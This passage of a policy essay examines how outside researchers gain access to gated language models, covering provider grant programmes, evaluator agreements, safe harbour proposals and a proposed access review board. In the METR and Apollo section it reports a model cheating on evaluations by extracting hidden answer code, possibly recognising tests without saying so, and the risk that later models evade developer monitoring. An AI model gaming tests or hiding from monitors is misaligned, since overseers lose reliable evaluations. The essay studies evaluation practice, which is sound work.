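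An auditor can correct for some of this if the provider marks the rerouted replies, as Anthropic does. She can leave them out and report that the main model got 80% of the remaining 800 questions right. But a filter for dangerous biology will reroute more of the difficult biology questions, which makes the main model look better than it is. If the auditor doesn't know how the main model would have done on the missing 200, she can say only that its score on all 1,000 would be between 64% and 84%.

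If the provider hides an intervention, as Anthropic at first did with Claude Fable 5, the auditor can't make even this correction.

### Should researchers have to justify using a gated model?

Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024), in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, argue that academics who choose these models should justify the choice. In a 2023 post, the language researcher Anna Rogers had already argued for a narrower rule, that nobody should have to compare their work with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible (quoted in Willison, *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*). ACL Rolling Review, a major reviewing system for language research, now tells reviewers not to demand such comparisons.

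*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that psychologists prioritize open models and report their methods in a standard way. Michaelov and colleagues go further. They want researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible and otherwise to explain what could go wrong and what they did about it. They would let reviewers reject a paper that fails to do so.

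Justifying the use of a gated model doesn't make a study reproducible, and researchers could easily reduce the justification to a stock sentence saying they used the best model available. Michaelov and colleagues generally don't accept that reason, because the comparisons that make a gated model look best have the same problems. They do accept using one to show that a task is possible or to produce solutions that people can check. A valid mathematical proof, for example, stays valid after the provider retires the model that produced it.

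The strongest objection to avoiding gated models is that hundreds of millions of people use them. An auditor who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives women worse advice about pay can't find out by testing a model that hardly anyone uses. The 76% in the fallback example might even be the right number for her purpose, since customers get the rerouted answers too. Michaelov and colleagues agree that research on AI's effects on people should generally use the systems people have, and ask only that researchers say this is why they chose them.

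Other fields have long studied things they can't keep from changing. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, which deals mainly with economics, argues that commercial language models raise much the same problems as licensed software and online services, and that researchers can preserve the outputs they get from such services. Opinion polls are similar. Nobody can repeat last June's poll, but anyone with the questions and answers can check the pollster's calculations, and a second pollster could have asked the same questions that month.

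An auditor of a chatbot can publish her prompts, the full replies, the dates and the exact version, and ask another team to run the test in the same week. That is enough to support a claim about what the service did at the time, but not to explain why it did it. She could look for an explanation inside an open-weight model, but she would not know whether it also held for the gated model that most people use.

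## Researcher access programmes and the risks of working without one

Some providers give selected researchers free credits, early access to models, or permission to make requests that the rules ordinarily forbid. The provider decides who takes part, what they may do with the model and sometimes what they may publish. Researchers who are turned down can still buy API access, but the provider may close their accounts if their work breaks its rules.

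### How providers chose their first academic partners

In 2019 OpenAI gave some outsiders early access to GPT-2, an approach it called "partnership-based model sharing", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI. OpenAI chose the partners itself, and other academics had to wait for the public release.

OpenAI's academic access programme for GPT-3 admitted very few of its tens of thousands of applicants. It gave priority to research on fairness and representation, and OpenAI named the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI as partners that already had results. Two of the three early studies of GPT-3 came from these institutions, so OpenAI was willing to admit researchers who published unflattering findings.

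Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur who had criticised GPT-2, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked OpenAI several times for research access to GPT-3. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, they wrote that OpenAI had put them off indefinitely while giving journalists access, and called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their tests for them.

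In one test, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." When Marcus and Davis reworded the question at greater length, with instructions and two possible answers, GPT-3 produced the correct answer, that the mixture was safe. Their few examples showed that GPT-3 could make such mistakes, but not how often it did or how much the wording mattered. To find out, they would have had to ask a colleague to do a lot of work, running each question many times in many versions.

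OpenAI's refusal to give Marcus access doesn't by itself show that it was avoiding critics, because tens of thousands of other people were also waiting. The refusal still looks bad because Marcus was a known sceptic. If OpenAI had published its criteria and decisions, outsiders could have checked whether sceptics waited longer than other applicants.

Microsoft chose its academic partners even more narrowly. In February 2020 it showed its 17-billion-parameter model to a small group of academics, according to its announcement, *Turing-NLG*. In 2021 it started the Turing Academic Program, which offered "leading academics and researchers" a private preview of its models and worked with nine institutions, eight American and one Swiss. Participants collaborated closely with the scientists who had built the models. In one project, statisticians at Berkeley and a researcher in San Francisco worked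 with Microsoft staff, including a vice-president.

Working with a model's developers helps researchers when the documentation is thin, but it also means that people with a stake in the results help to produce them. Such a project is closer to a collaboration than to an audit. Microsoft has since ended the programme. In April 2023 it started a larger one, which gives academics access to models through its cloud service. Microsoft says this programme has supported 200 projects at universities in 15 countries. Its purpose is to speed up the development and use of large models, and examining them critically is at most part of that.

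### What a grant buys today

OpenAI and Anthropic now run standing programmes that give researchers free API credits. OpenAI reopened its programme in February 2025 and explains the rules in its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic gives its programme's terms in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Up to $1,000, valid for a year | $1,000, rarely more |
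| Who may apply | People at universities, other research organisations and research non-profits | Researchers in AI safety and alignment |
| Subjects | Safety, fairness, effects on society, misuse, how models work, and others | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Decisions | Every three months, with an email to each applicant | Every month, with a reply only to successful applicants |
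| Models | Those on public sale | Those on public sale |
| Exemption from the usage policy | No | No |

Both companies accept applicants only from countries where they offer their service. The US government can restrict access further. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, after nearly three weeks in which no customer could use it, even with credits.

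The application process can hold up a study. A researcher who applies to OpenAI in early July has to wait for the September review, then another four to six weeks for the credits. If she moves to a different university, she can't transfer the credits and has to apply again. Anthropic once asked alignment researchers to email a short research plan with links to their past work, and promised to respond within a few business days. It now sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and says it can't explain its decisions to rejected applicants.

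Suppose she gets the full $1,000 and wants to find the failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries. She can afford about 33,000 queries at the three cents each that Claude Fable 5 cost in the earlier example, which gives her about a 28% chance (1 − e^(−0.33)) of seeing the failure at least once. At OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, she could afford about 91,000 somewhat longer queries and would have a 60% chance. The grant is enough for a study like the one that gave GPT-3 the same opening about Muslims 100 times, but not for reliably finding rare failures in an expensive model.

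The companies are more generous to people who use their models for other science. Anthropic (2026) has a separate programme for scientific projects, particularly in biology. The University of British Columbia's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) gives the maximum grant as $20,000, while The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* gives it as $20,000 a month. If Anthropic gave such grants for auditing, even the lower figure would buy the auditor about 667,000 queries and a 99.9% chance of seeing her rare failure. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that 100,000 academics could use its advanced models free through 2027 (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). The eligible fields in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* are the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science, so a sociologist who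 studies discrimination in hiring would not qualify.

Academics who want to apply a model receive more help than those who want to find out what is wrong with it, but this doesn't show that the companies want to avoid scrutiny. A biologist who makes a discovery with Claude benefits both the public and Anthropic, so the company has two reasons to support her.

Some of the terms also conflict with the research the programmes are supposed to support. OpenAI invites proposals on how its models work internally, but its credits cover only the publicly available models, and its commercial API doesn't return activations. Applicants could learn something by prompting GPT-6.2 Sol, or they could study another developer's open-weight model, but then they would need computers instead of OpenAI's credits. Anthropic's programme doesn't include fine-tuning.

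In special cases, Anthropic gives researchers access to certain retired models at the normal price, under an arrangement separate from its grants. This could let someone repeat an old study that would otherwise be impossible to check, though Anthropic decides which models and cases qualify.

### Evaluators who test models without safeguards

A biologist who asks Claude to analyse her data only needs to use the model. An auditor who wants to trace why the model gives women worse advice needs to study its activations. If she wants to know how dangerous the model would be once someone got past its filters, she needs a version that doesn't refuse or reroute her questions. A provider can offer that version through an API without revealing anything about the model's internal workings.

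In 2026, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, access to GPT-5.6 Sol for evaluation. METR (2026) received both the final model and a version it described as "railfree", apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning, which ordinary customers can't see, and answered a questionnaire about the risks.

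METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. METR was trying to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Without safeguards in the way, METR could observe the cheating directly, but this deeper access did not make the result easy to interpret.

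METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood informally that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it says their review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on information it hadn't made public. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. It still supported the arrangement as a way to develop methods for outside testing.

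Apollo Research, another group that studies AI safety, also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without saying so. Outsiders who can't read the model's reasoning would have struggled to notice the change.

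METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and reported this to METR. But if a later model seemed to misbehave less, it might only have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and METR said testers can't rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

Government testers don't always get what they need either. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch and that its outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites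 a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the institute access. The institute had tested an earlier Mythos model.

Anthropic reported that both outsiders and its own staff had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Other independent testers had to work with those safeguards switched on, so they could not tell how capable the underlying model was. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, however, that a score without the safeguards describes a version the public can't use. An evaluator who wants to know both how dangerous a model could be and what customers receive needs to test both versions, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

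RUSI found no agreement on what counts as adequate access for independent evaluators. METR's terms were good by current standards, but they came from a private agreement with one company about one model, and other evaluators can't demand the same terms.

### Why security-testing schemes suit few academics

Providers have also given some security specialists versions of their models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI lets vetted defenders use such a version of GPT-5.5 to look for bugs and study malicious software, as Axios reported in June 2026, and Anthropic was preparing a similar programme. These defenders use the model to examine other software, so the access would be of little use to a researcher testing whether the model itself treats job applicants fairly.

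OpenAI also has a network of outside specialists who test its models. The company commissions the tests and decides which members take part, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. The network is useful to OpenAI when it needs an expert in a field such as chemistry, but less useful to an academic with her own research question, because OpenAI sets the questions.

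Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, let researchers take more initiative. Anthropic recommends its bounty programme to people who study jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's refusals). But the practices of security research don't suit many studies of language models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy asks researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That makes sense for a flaw that exposes customers' passwords, since one demonstration is enough and more would do further damage, but an auditor measuring bias may need thousands of answers.

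The policy also asks researchers to coordinate with Anthropic before they reveal a vulnerability. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to agree on the timing. A short delay is reasonable if publication would help attackers before the company can fix the flaw. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that a model gives women worse advice, because publishing it would not help attackers, and women who rely on the advice would benefit from knowing sooner.

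### Research without permission

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, described the risks to researchers who test commercial models without a provider's permission. Most leading companies' terms prohibited attempts to bypass safeguards, which many of these studies require. The group knew of researchers who had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, but withheld most of the details to protect them, so readers can't judge how common or how unjustified these bans were. The group also said that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

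The safe harbour paper describes a case involving Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist, showed with Gary Marcus that the program would produce images very close to existing films and other works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refunds. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the paper, so he had an interest in the matter, but he also had first-hand knowledge of it.

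A university group may use the same account to test for bias, build software and teach a class. If a student's test of dangerous prompts gets the account suspended, all that work stops. In informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who chose milder tests to avoid trouble, or shared their findings only with a few personal contacts. These conversations could understate the problem, because the people most afraid of the consequences may never have started.

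Researchers may also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It isn't clear how either law applies to someone who tricks a chatbot with words. OpenAI made a similar argument in court when the New York Times sued it over copyright, claiming that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking. An academic is in a different position from a newspaper suing for money, but a university's lawyers could reasonably take that claim into account.

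Open-weight models remove the risk of a ban, since researchers can run them on their own computers. This is one reason so much testing has concentrated on Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 still came with conditions. Its licence ended if someone used the model's outputs in a lawsuit about intellectual property.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two protections to people who study their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue these researchers, and under a technical safe harbour, it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. Both would cover research into conventional security flaws and into any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech.

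In return, the proposal would require researchers to test only the systems the company had opened to testing, avoid harming other users, respect people's privacy and report flaws promptly. They would also keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, before publishing it. If an auditor found that Claude refuses to write threats in English but writes them in a less common language, she could report this, publish it three months later, and appeal if an automatic filter had closed her account in the meantime.

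The legal protection would depend on what researchers did rather than who they were, which matters to those without famous employers. It would protect researchers only from the company, because no company can exempt anyone from criminal law, and producing some kinds of images is a crime even for research.

A criminal could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the pretence would not help him, because he would have to prove afterwards that he had followed the rules. This works well for lawsuits, which take place after the event, but less well for accounts, because someone who uses an exempt account to get instructions for a weapon still has them after the company discovers the misuse. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies may need to review some exemptions in advance. Companies could let universities or non-profit organisations decide which accounts to trust,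 so that the company being studied doesn't make every decision.

When the group compared seven companies' policies in early 2024, only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. Some companies offered safe harbours, but mostly for conventional security research. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers could hardly rely on being protected.

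OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the group's proposal, though the group found the new scope somewhat unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same people, said that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief relied on the previous year's comparison of seven companies, so it isn't independent confirmation.

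In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of them could adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Firms that adopt it agree not to sue researchers who test their AI systems in good faith, and to support those researchers if someone else sues them. CyberScoop's report on the launch named no AI developer that had signed up, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered its request for comment.

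*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses how much developers disclose, including whether they publish a policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. This puts some pressure on developers to state their position. However, the criterion covers only disclosure, so a developer could meet it with a policy that gave researchers little protection.

The companies have done less to protect researchers from losing their accounts than from lawsuits. OpenAI lets a researcher appeal if she thinks it suspended her by mistake, which meets one of the requests in the proposal. Anthropic lets people who already collaborate closely with one of its employees ask for an exemption from the usage policy, and the employee starts the process. This rule formalises an advantage like the one Longpre and colleagues had complained about at OpenAI, where researchers had a strong impression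 that knowing an employee made it easier to get into the company's programmes.

### The case for limiting access, and the test of motive

Providers have practical reasons to be selective. If an Anthropic employee spent ten minutes on each application, one week's 2,000 applications would take more than 330 hours to read. Checking whether an applicant can safely handle a model without safeguards would take much longer, and a mistake could be serious. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". An attacker might also gain access by stealing an honest researcher's password.

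A provider also cannot always identify honest researchers by their questions. Anthropic points out that a question useful to a biologist or a security specialist may be just as useful to someone who wants to cause harm. A provider that exempts anyone with a university email address would have to trust every student and anyone who has broken into a student's account. Relying on employees' recommendations is unfair to outsiders, but it is an easy way to find people whom someone at the company already knows and trusts.

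These reasons support strict rules for weapons and hacking better than they support the other limits. A study of how a chatbot advises men and women about pay seldom needs dangerous answers, so security can't explain why Anthropic would give it a grant only if it counted as safety research. A shortage of staff could, but Anthropic could pay universities to review applications, or let an outside board do so, as Liang and colleagues suggested. OpenAI's offer to 100,000 academics suggests that checking affiliations on a large scale is feasible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could judge whether that many people would handle an unrestricted model responsibly.

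The fourth test of motive was whether a developer gives access to trusted researchers who bring it no revenue. OpenAI partly passes. It gave METR, a non-profit organisation, a version of its model that it would not sell to the public, and METR reported that the model cheated. In 2020 it also worked with academics whose findings embarrassed it. A company that used safety only as an excuse to protect its sales would have had little reason to do either, although favourable attention from respected testers has some commercial value.

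Anthropic also passes in part, since it gave non-profit software groups access to Mythos to fix flaws and gives free credits to people who study AI safety. But those credits cover only the public models, and few outsiders can study the internals of any provider's best models. Worry about stolen weights doesn't fully explain this, though it may be sincere, because a trusted researcher could run her experiments on the developer's own machines without having a copy. Providers could still reasonably fear that she would tell a competitor how their models work, but a confidentiality agreement like METR's could deal with much of that commercial concern.

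## Stanford CRFM's 2022 proposal for shared release norms

In a May 2022 post, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich proposed a review board of outsiders and developers to advise on which researchers should get access to a foundation model. Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, that people can adapt to many tasks. Bommasani and Liang (2021) had already argued in *Reflections on Foundation Models* that the field needed open discussion to arrive at the right norms, and the 2022 post suggested a procedure for reaching them.

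### Limits as well as access

Liang and colleagues use "release" to mean giving outside researchers access to a model, its code or its data. They exclude products and trials with users, so building a model into a search engine used by millions would not count as releasing it.

Liang and colleagues had two objections to letting each developer decide alone how to release its models. A single developer that released a dangerous model could harm people everywhere, whatever precautions its rivals took. Developers also failed to learn from one another. For instance, other companies could avoid repeating OpenAI's experiment with limits on output length only if they heard about the result. Liang and colleagues added that the economic pressure to move quickly leads companies to spend too little on responsible development.

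The first objection is a reason to restrict access, so citing the post as a plea for open weights misreads it. Liang and colleagues wanted many more researchers, from more countries and disciplines, to examine models, because no company can foresee every problem. But they warned that a broad release, even one meant for researchers, could let someone deploy a model without safeguards. They argued that even if every model of 2022 were safe to publish, later ones might not be. They used "democratization" to mean fair procedures for deciding together who gets access, not access for everyone.

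### What, to whom, when and how

Liang and colleagues divided the decision to release a model into four questions, the first of which is what to release. Direct assets let a researcher use an existing model, and the developer can provide them in three main ways. It can run a test for her, which gives the developer the most control but takes up its staff's time and prevents her from adjusting her questions as she goes. It can offer her an API, or it can give her the weights, which she would need to develop a new fine-tuning method, for example.

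Indirect assets, such as papers, training code, training data and computing power, help researchers understand how developers built a model or train a new one. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether removing forum posts from the training data would make a model less racist has to train one model with the posts and one without. Access to a finished model cannot replace that experiment. Liang and colleagues therefore considered computing power essential to long-term improvements. They also counted a paper as a form of release, since a wealthy group might rebuild a model from a sufficiently detailed description, though in practice papers leave too much out.

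The second question is who should get access. A developer usually gives access first to colleagues it knows and trusts, then to people who apply through a public call, and finally to the general public. Liang and colleagues were most interested in the middle group, because it includes people the developer doesn't know without opening access to everyone.

The third question is when to widen access. The proposal would make each step depend on conditions, such as whether the model meets a safety standard, whether outsiders have had time to study it, and what other models already exist. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was still withholding GPT-3's weights after BLOOM was released.

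The fourth question, how, concerns what happens after release. Researchers should be able to report faults publicly, as programmers report software bugs, and developers should tell users when they change or retire a model. Codex users got only three days' notice, so a duty to give notice would need a minimum period to be of much use.

### How the board would work

The board would handle a request for access in five steps:

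1. A developer announces which models it is offering and which research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal that states her goals, the access she needs and how she would manage ethical and security risks.
3. The board, which includes the developer, reviews the proposal and can ask her questions.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it, and the developer makes the final decision.
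5. If the developer approves, it gives her the access.

Liang and colleagues wanted the board to include people from universities, industry and civil society who understood both the technology and its effects on society. They thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board with no developers might make impractical recommendations. At least three members, including one from the developer, would review each proposal. These reviewers would judge its scientific merit, importance and ethical safeguards, and could negotiate with the researcher over the type of access.

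The developer could reject the board's advice, but the wider community would be able to see that it had. Liang and colleagues also expected discussion among the reviewers to change the minds of some developers who might otherwise have rejected the advice. Under their proposal, norms would build up from individual decisions, much as case law does, rather than from a code of rules written in advance.

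### A study of memorised phone numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a gated model has memorised people's phone numbers from its training data. She would learn little by asking for the numbers, since the model may refuse to give a number it has memorised. Instead, she recruits 200 volunteers whose numbers appear on old web pages. For each volunteer, she takes a sentence that gives their name and number and makes 9,999 false versions by changing only the last four digits. She then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the 10,000 sentences.

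If the model has learned nothing about a volunteer, the true number has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking first. Across 200 volunteers she would expect about 0.02 first places by luck, so even three would be strong evidence of memorisation.

She needs the probabilities of tokens in sentences she supplies, but an API may return them only for text the model writes. The study would otherwise be cheap, since two million sentences of 30 tokens each would cost about $600 at Claude Fable 5's launch price for input.

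When the developer calls for proposals, she sends the board three pages with her results from a trial on GPT-2, the volunteers' consent and a promise not to publish any numbers. The board assigns her proposal to a privacy lawyer, a computer scientist and one of the developer's engineers. The engineer objects that rivals could use token probabilities to copy the model. The computer scientist suggests that the developer do the calculation itself and return only each true number's rank among the 10,000, which would be almost useless to a rival. All three reviewers accept this, and the board recommends approval.

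The developer can still refuse. The researcher would then have no way to run the study, but other people would know that the company had turned down a $600 privacy test its own engineer had accepted. The board has no real power over a developer beyond this embarrassment. Even if the developer agrees to the compromise, the researcher has to trust the company to do the calculation correctly.

### Why would a developer join?

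Liang and colleagues expected developers to join because the board would give them advice, bring them help from outside researchers and relieve them of sole responsibility for release decisions. Those benefits would appeal most to companies that already wanted to cooperate. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could stay out, or could join and offer only an old model. The public would see when the company overruled the board, but would not know which studies researchers had been unable to propose.

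Confidentiality could weaken the pressure further. Liang and colleagues let the board decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and decisions, though they recommended openness unless there was a compelling reason against it. A developer that rejected the phone-number study could say its reasons were a trade secret. Outsiders would learn that it had refused, but they could not judge whether it wanted to protect its model from rivals or avoid bad publicity.

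A few years earlier, King and Persily (2019) had designed a scheme for Facebook's data that dealt with some of these problems. Their paper, *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, observed that companies won't give the same researcher both full access to their information and freedom to publish, so the scheme split the two between separate groups. Senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside the company and give up the right to publish from what they saw. Other academics would apply for particular datasets and publish without the company's approval.

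King and Persily founded Social Science One to run the scheme. Its academics, not Facebook, made the final choice of researchers. If Facebook withheld information it had promised, the organisation had a duty to say so publicly, without asking the company's permission. On paper, it was much stronger than CRFM's board, which could only advise and whose reviewers would have had no right to look inside a company.

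Facebook had unusual reasons to agree. King and Persily developed the plan in the days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began when an academic broke Facebook's rules by selling users' data to a company. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Taking stock of an initial project to understand social media’s impact*, Facebook wanted to show lawmakers that it was determined to find the causes of its problems. Language model developers were under no comparable pressure in May 2022.

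King and Persily also doubted that many companies would help with research designed solely to evaluate their own conduct unless they could learn how to improve their products. A developer might help with the phone-number study, because it could use the results to fix a privacy problem. It would be less willing to help with a study of whether it had exaggerated its safety claims.

### What happened to the Facebook scheme

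The project began in April 2018 with money from several charitable foundations. By August 2019 Facebook still had not delivered the main dataset, a record of links people had shared on the site. In *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, Nelson (2019) explained that the funders had set a deadline of 30 September. Her council, which handled the grants, paused its reviews of new proposals. In October the funders decided to withdraw at the end of the year.

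In December the co-chairs and European advisers of Social Science One publicly called the situation "untenable". They pointed out that Facebook already approved businesses to use its APIs, and asked it to do the same for scientists. Facebook made the full dataset available in February 2020, about 22 months after the project began. The complaint may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did, because Facebook had been working on the data since long before.

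Facebook had practical reasons for the delay. It told BuzzFeed News that nearly 20 employees were working on the project and that the technical problem was harder than expected. According to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*, the dataset summarised 38 million links in more than 10 trillion numbers. It also had to protect the privacy of the people who had shared or read the links. The Hewlett Foundation also blamed changing privacy law and the funders' own haste in setting up the project.

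Sarah Drinkwater of the Omidyar Network, another funder, was blunter in *Lessons learned and our continued pledge* (2020). She agreed that the project "did not succeed" and said the biggest reason was Facebook's failure to deliver on time. Her organisation had promised $1.35 million if the project met certain milestones, and never paid it. The project still produced some research. The Hewlett Foundation expected the council to fund 29 studies by more than 140 scholars in 21 countries.

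The academics made the final decision on who got access, but they could not make Facebook hand over the data for the studies they approved. A binding vote for CRFM's board would have had the same weakness unless a contract or law made it enforceable.

The Facebook scheme is a less reliable guide to how long a language model developer would take to give researchers access. A provider that already computes token probabilities can return them to one more account without first having to protect the privacy of billions of users. Giving a researcher secure access to weights on the company's own machines would take more work, and legal review could be slow in either case.

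### Checking what the company hands over

In their December 2019 statement, the co-chairs and advisers of Social Science One warned that researchers had to trust the platforms to supply complete and accurate data, and asked for independent auditors to verify it. In September 2021 Facebook announced that it had accidentally left about half of its American users, those with no detectable political leaning, out of the data. Researchers had already published studies based on the faulty data, and Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to theirs saying that it covered only users with a detectable political leaning.

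Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, repeated one analysis with the corrected figures. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The true figure was probably closer to the 2.5% they found in a representative panel, because Facebook's dataset left out links with fewer than 100 public shares. The correction did not change their main finding, that the dataset exaggerated how much fake news people read. The mistake was probably not deliberate, because it had made Facebook look worse than it was.

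The researcher with the phone numbers would face the same risk if the developer ranked the numbers for her. A bug could leave out some volunteers, and she might never notice. Under King and Persily's arrangement, but not CRFM's, a board member who had signed a confidentiality agreement could repeat the calculation for 20 of the volunteers on the developer's machines and check that the results matched, without showing anyone the raw probabilities.

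### Would review have been fast enough?

Researchers who wanted Facebook's data needed approval from their university's ethics board, then went through peer review and a separate ethics review. Their university also had to sign an agreement with the company, though Social Science One had negotiated its terms in advance. Liang and colleagues wanted a lighter process, with proposals of two or three pages and direct discussion between reviewers and applicants, and they set no deadline.

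A slow review can make a study of a language model impossible. If a researcher had applied on the day OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 in six months, and the board had taken four months to decide, she would have had two months for her experiments and no time to repeat them if a reviewer of her paper asked for more. A board could decide routine requests within a few weeks by relying on its earlier decisions, as Liang and colleagues hoped it eventually would, but it would have had none to rely on for the first applicants.

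### What CRFM did next

The board appears never to have been formed. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues were still proposing that outsiders help decide which researchers to trust. OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the participants in their own programmes.

Liang had an early opportunity to promote the idea in June 2022, when Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published their joint recommendations. In a statement of support published by OpenAI, he described the recommendations as high-level principles from the developers' point of view. He said it was essential to involve more people from universities, industry and civil society in working out detailed norms, and referred readers to the May post. The companies promised to revise their principles with the wider community and gave a contact email address, but they did not mention a board.

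The same month, Liang and Reich organised a statement against GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber, had trained it on more than three million threads from a notoriously racist section of the 4chan forum. He then used it to post over 30,000 comments there without revealing that a bot had written them. By 5 July the statement had 360 signatures, including some from people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. The statement acknowledged that researchers might have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, for example to detect it, but condemned how Kilcher had used his model.

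The campaign showed that people from rival companies could agree on a norm in a flagrant case. Their employers gave up nothing, however, since none of them had to open a model to a critic. Liang was still arguing for access. His Stanford HAI profile page, *Percy Liang*, lists an article from 3 July in which he explained the urgent need for norms that guarantee it.

CRFM's later projects relied less on developers' permission. One was HELM, a public set of tests for comparing different developers' language models. Outsiders can run such tests with black-box access, so they don't need a board to approve each one, but they are still limited to what the API returns. In a response to NTIA, Stanford HAI (2023), CRFM's parent institute, urged the US government to invest in public evaluations of foundation models. It warned that without more transparency, society would repeat the mistakes it had made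 with social media.

Another project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has scored developers since 2023 on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The researchers can score a company that refuses to take part, which the review board could not have done. For the 2025 edition, they gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

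The average score fell by 17 points to 41 out of 100. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) cautions that part of the fall may be due to the researchers adding new indicators and making several existing ones stricter. Those changes don't explain the drop in participation, which is a bad sign for any scheme that depends on developers volunteering.

Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that a company earns a point even for disclosing a bad practice, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders can examine its models. Companies that publish their models' weights aren't necessarily open about other things either. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight others, but DeepSeek got only 32 and Alibaba 26.

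IBM, which scored 95 in the 2025 edition, was the only company that let outsiders such as auditors see its training data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. It was also the only one to describe the data in enough detail for other researchers to reproduce it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that an API was still the most common way to release a model among those that Stanford's separate AI Index tracked in 2025. Liang and colleagues had written in 2022 that APIs were the most common form of direct access to models.

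## Alternatives to API-only access, and what each costs

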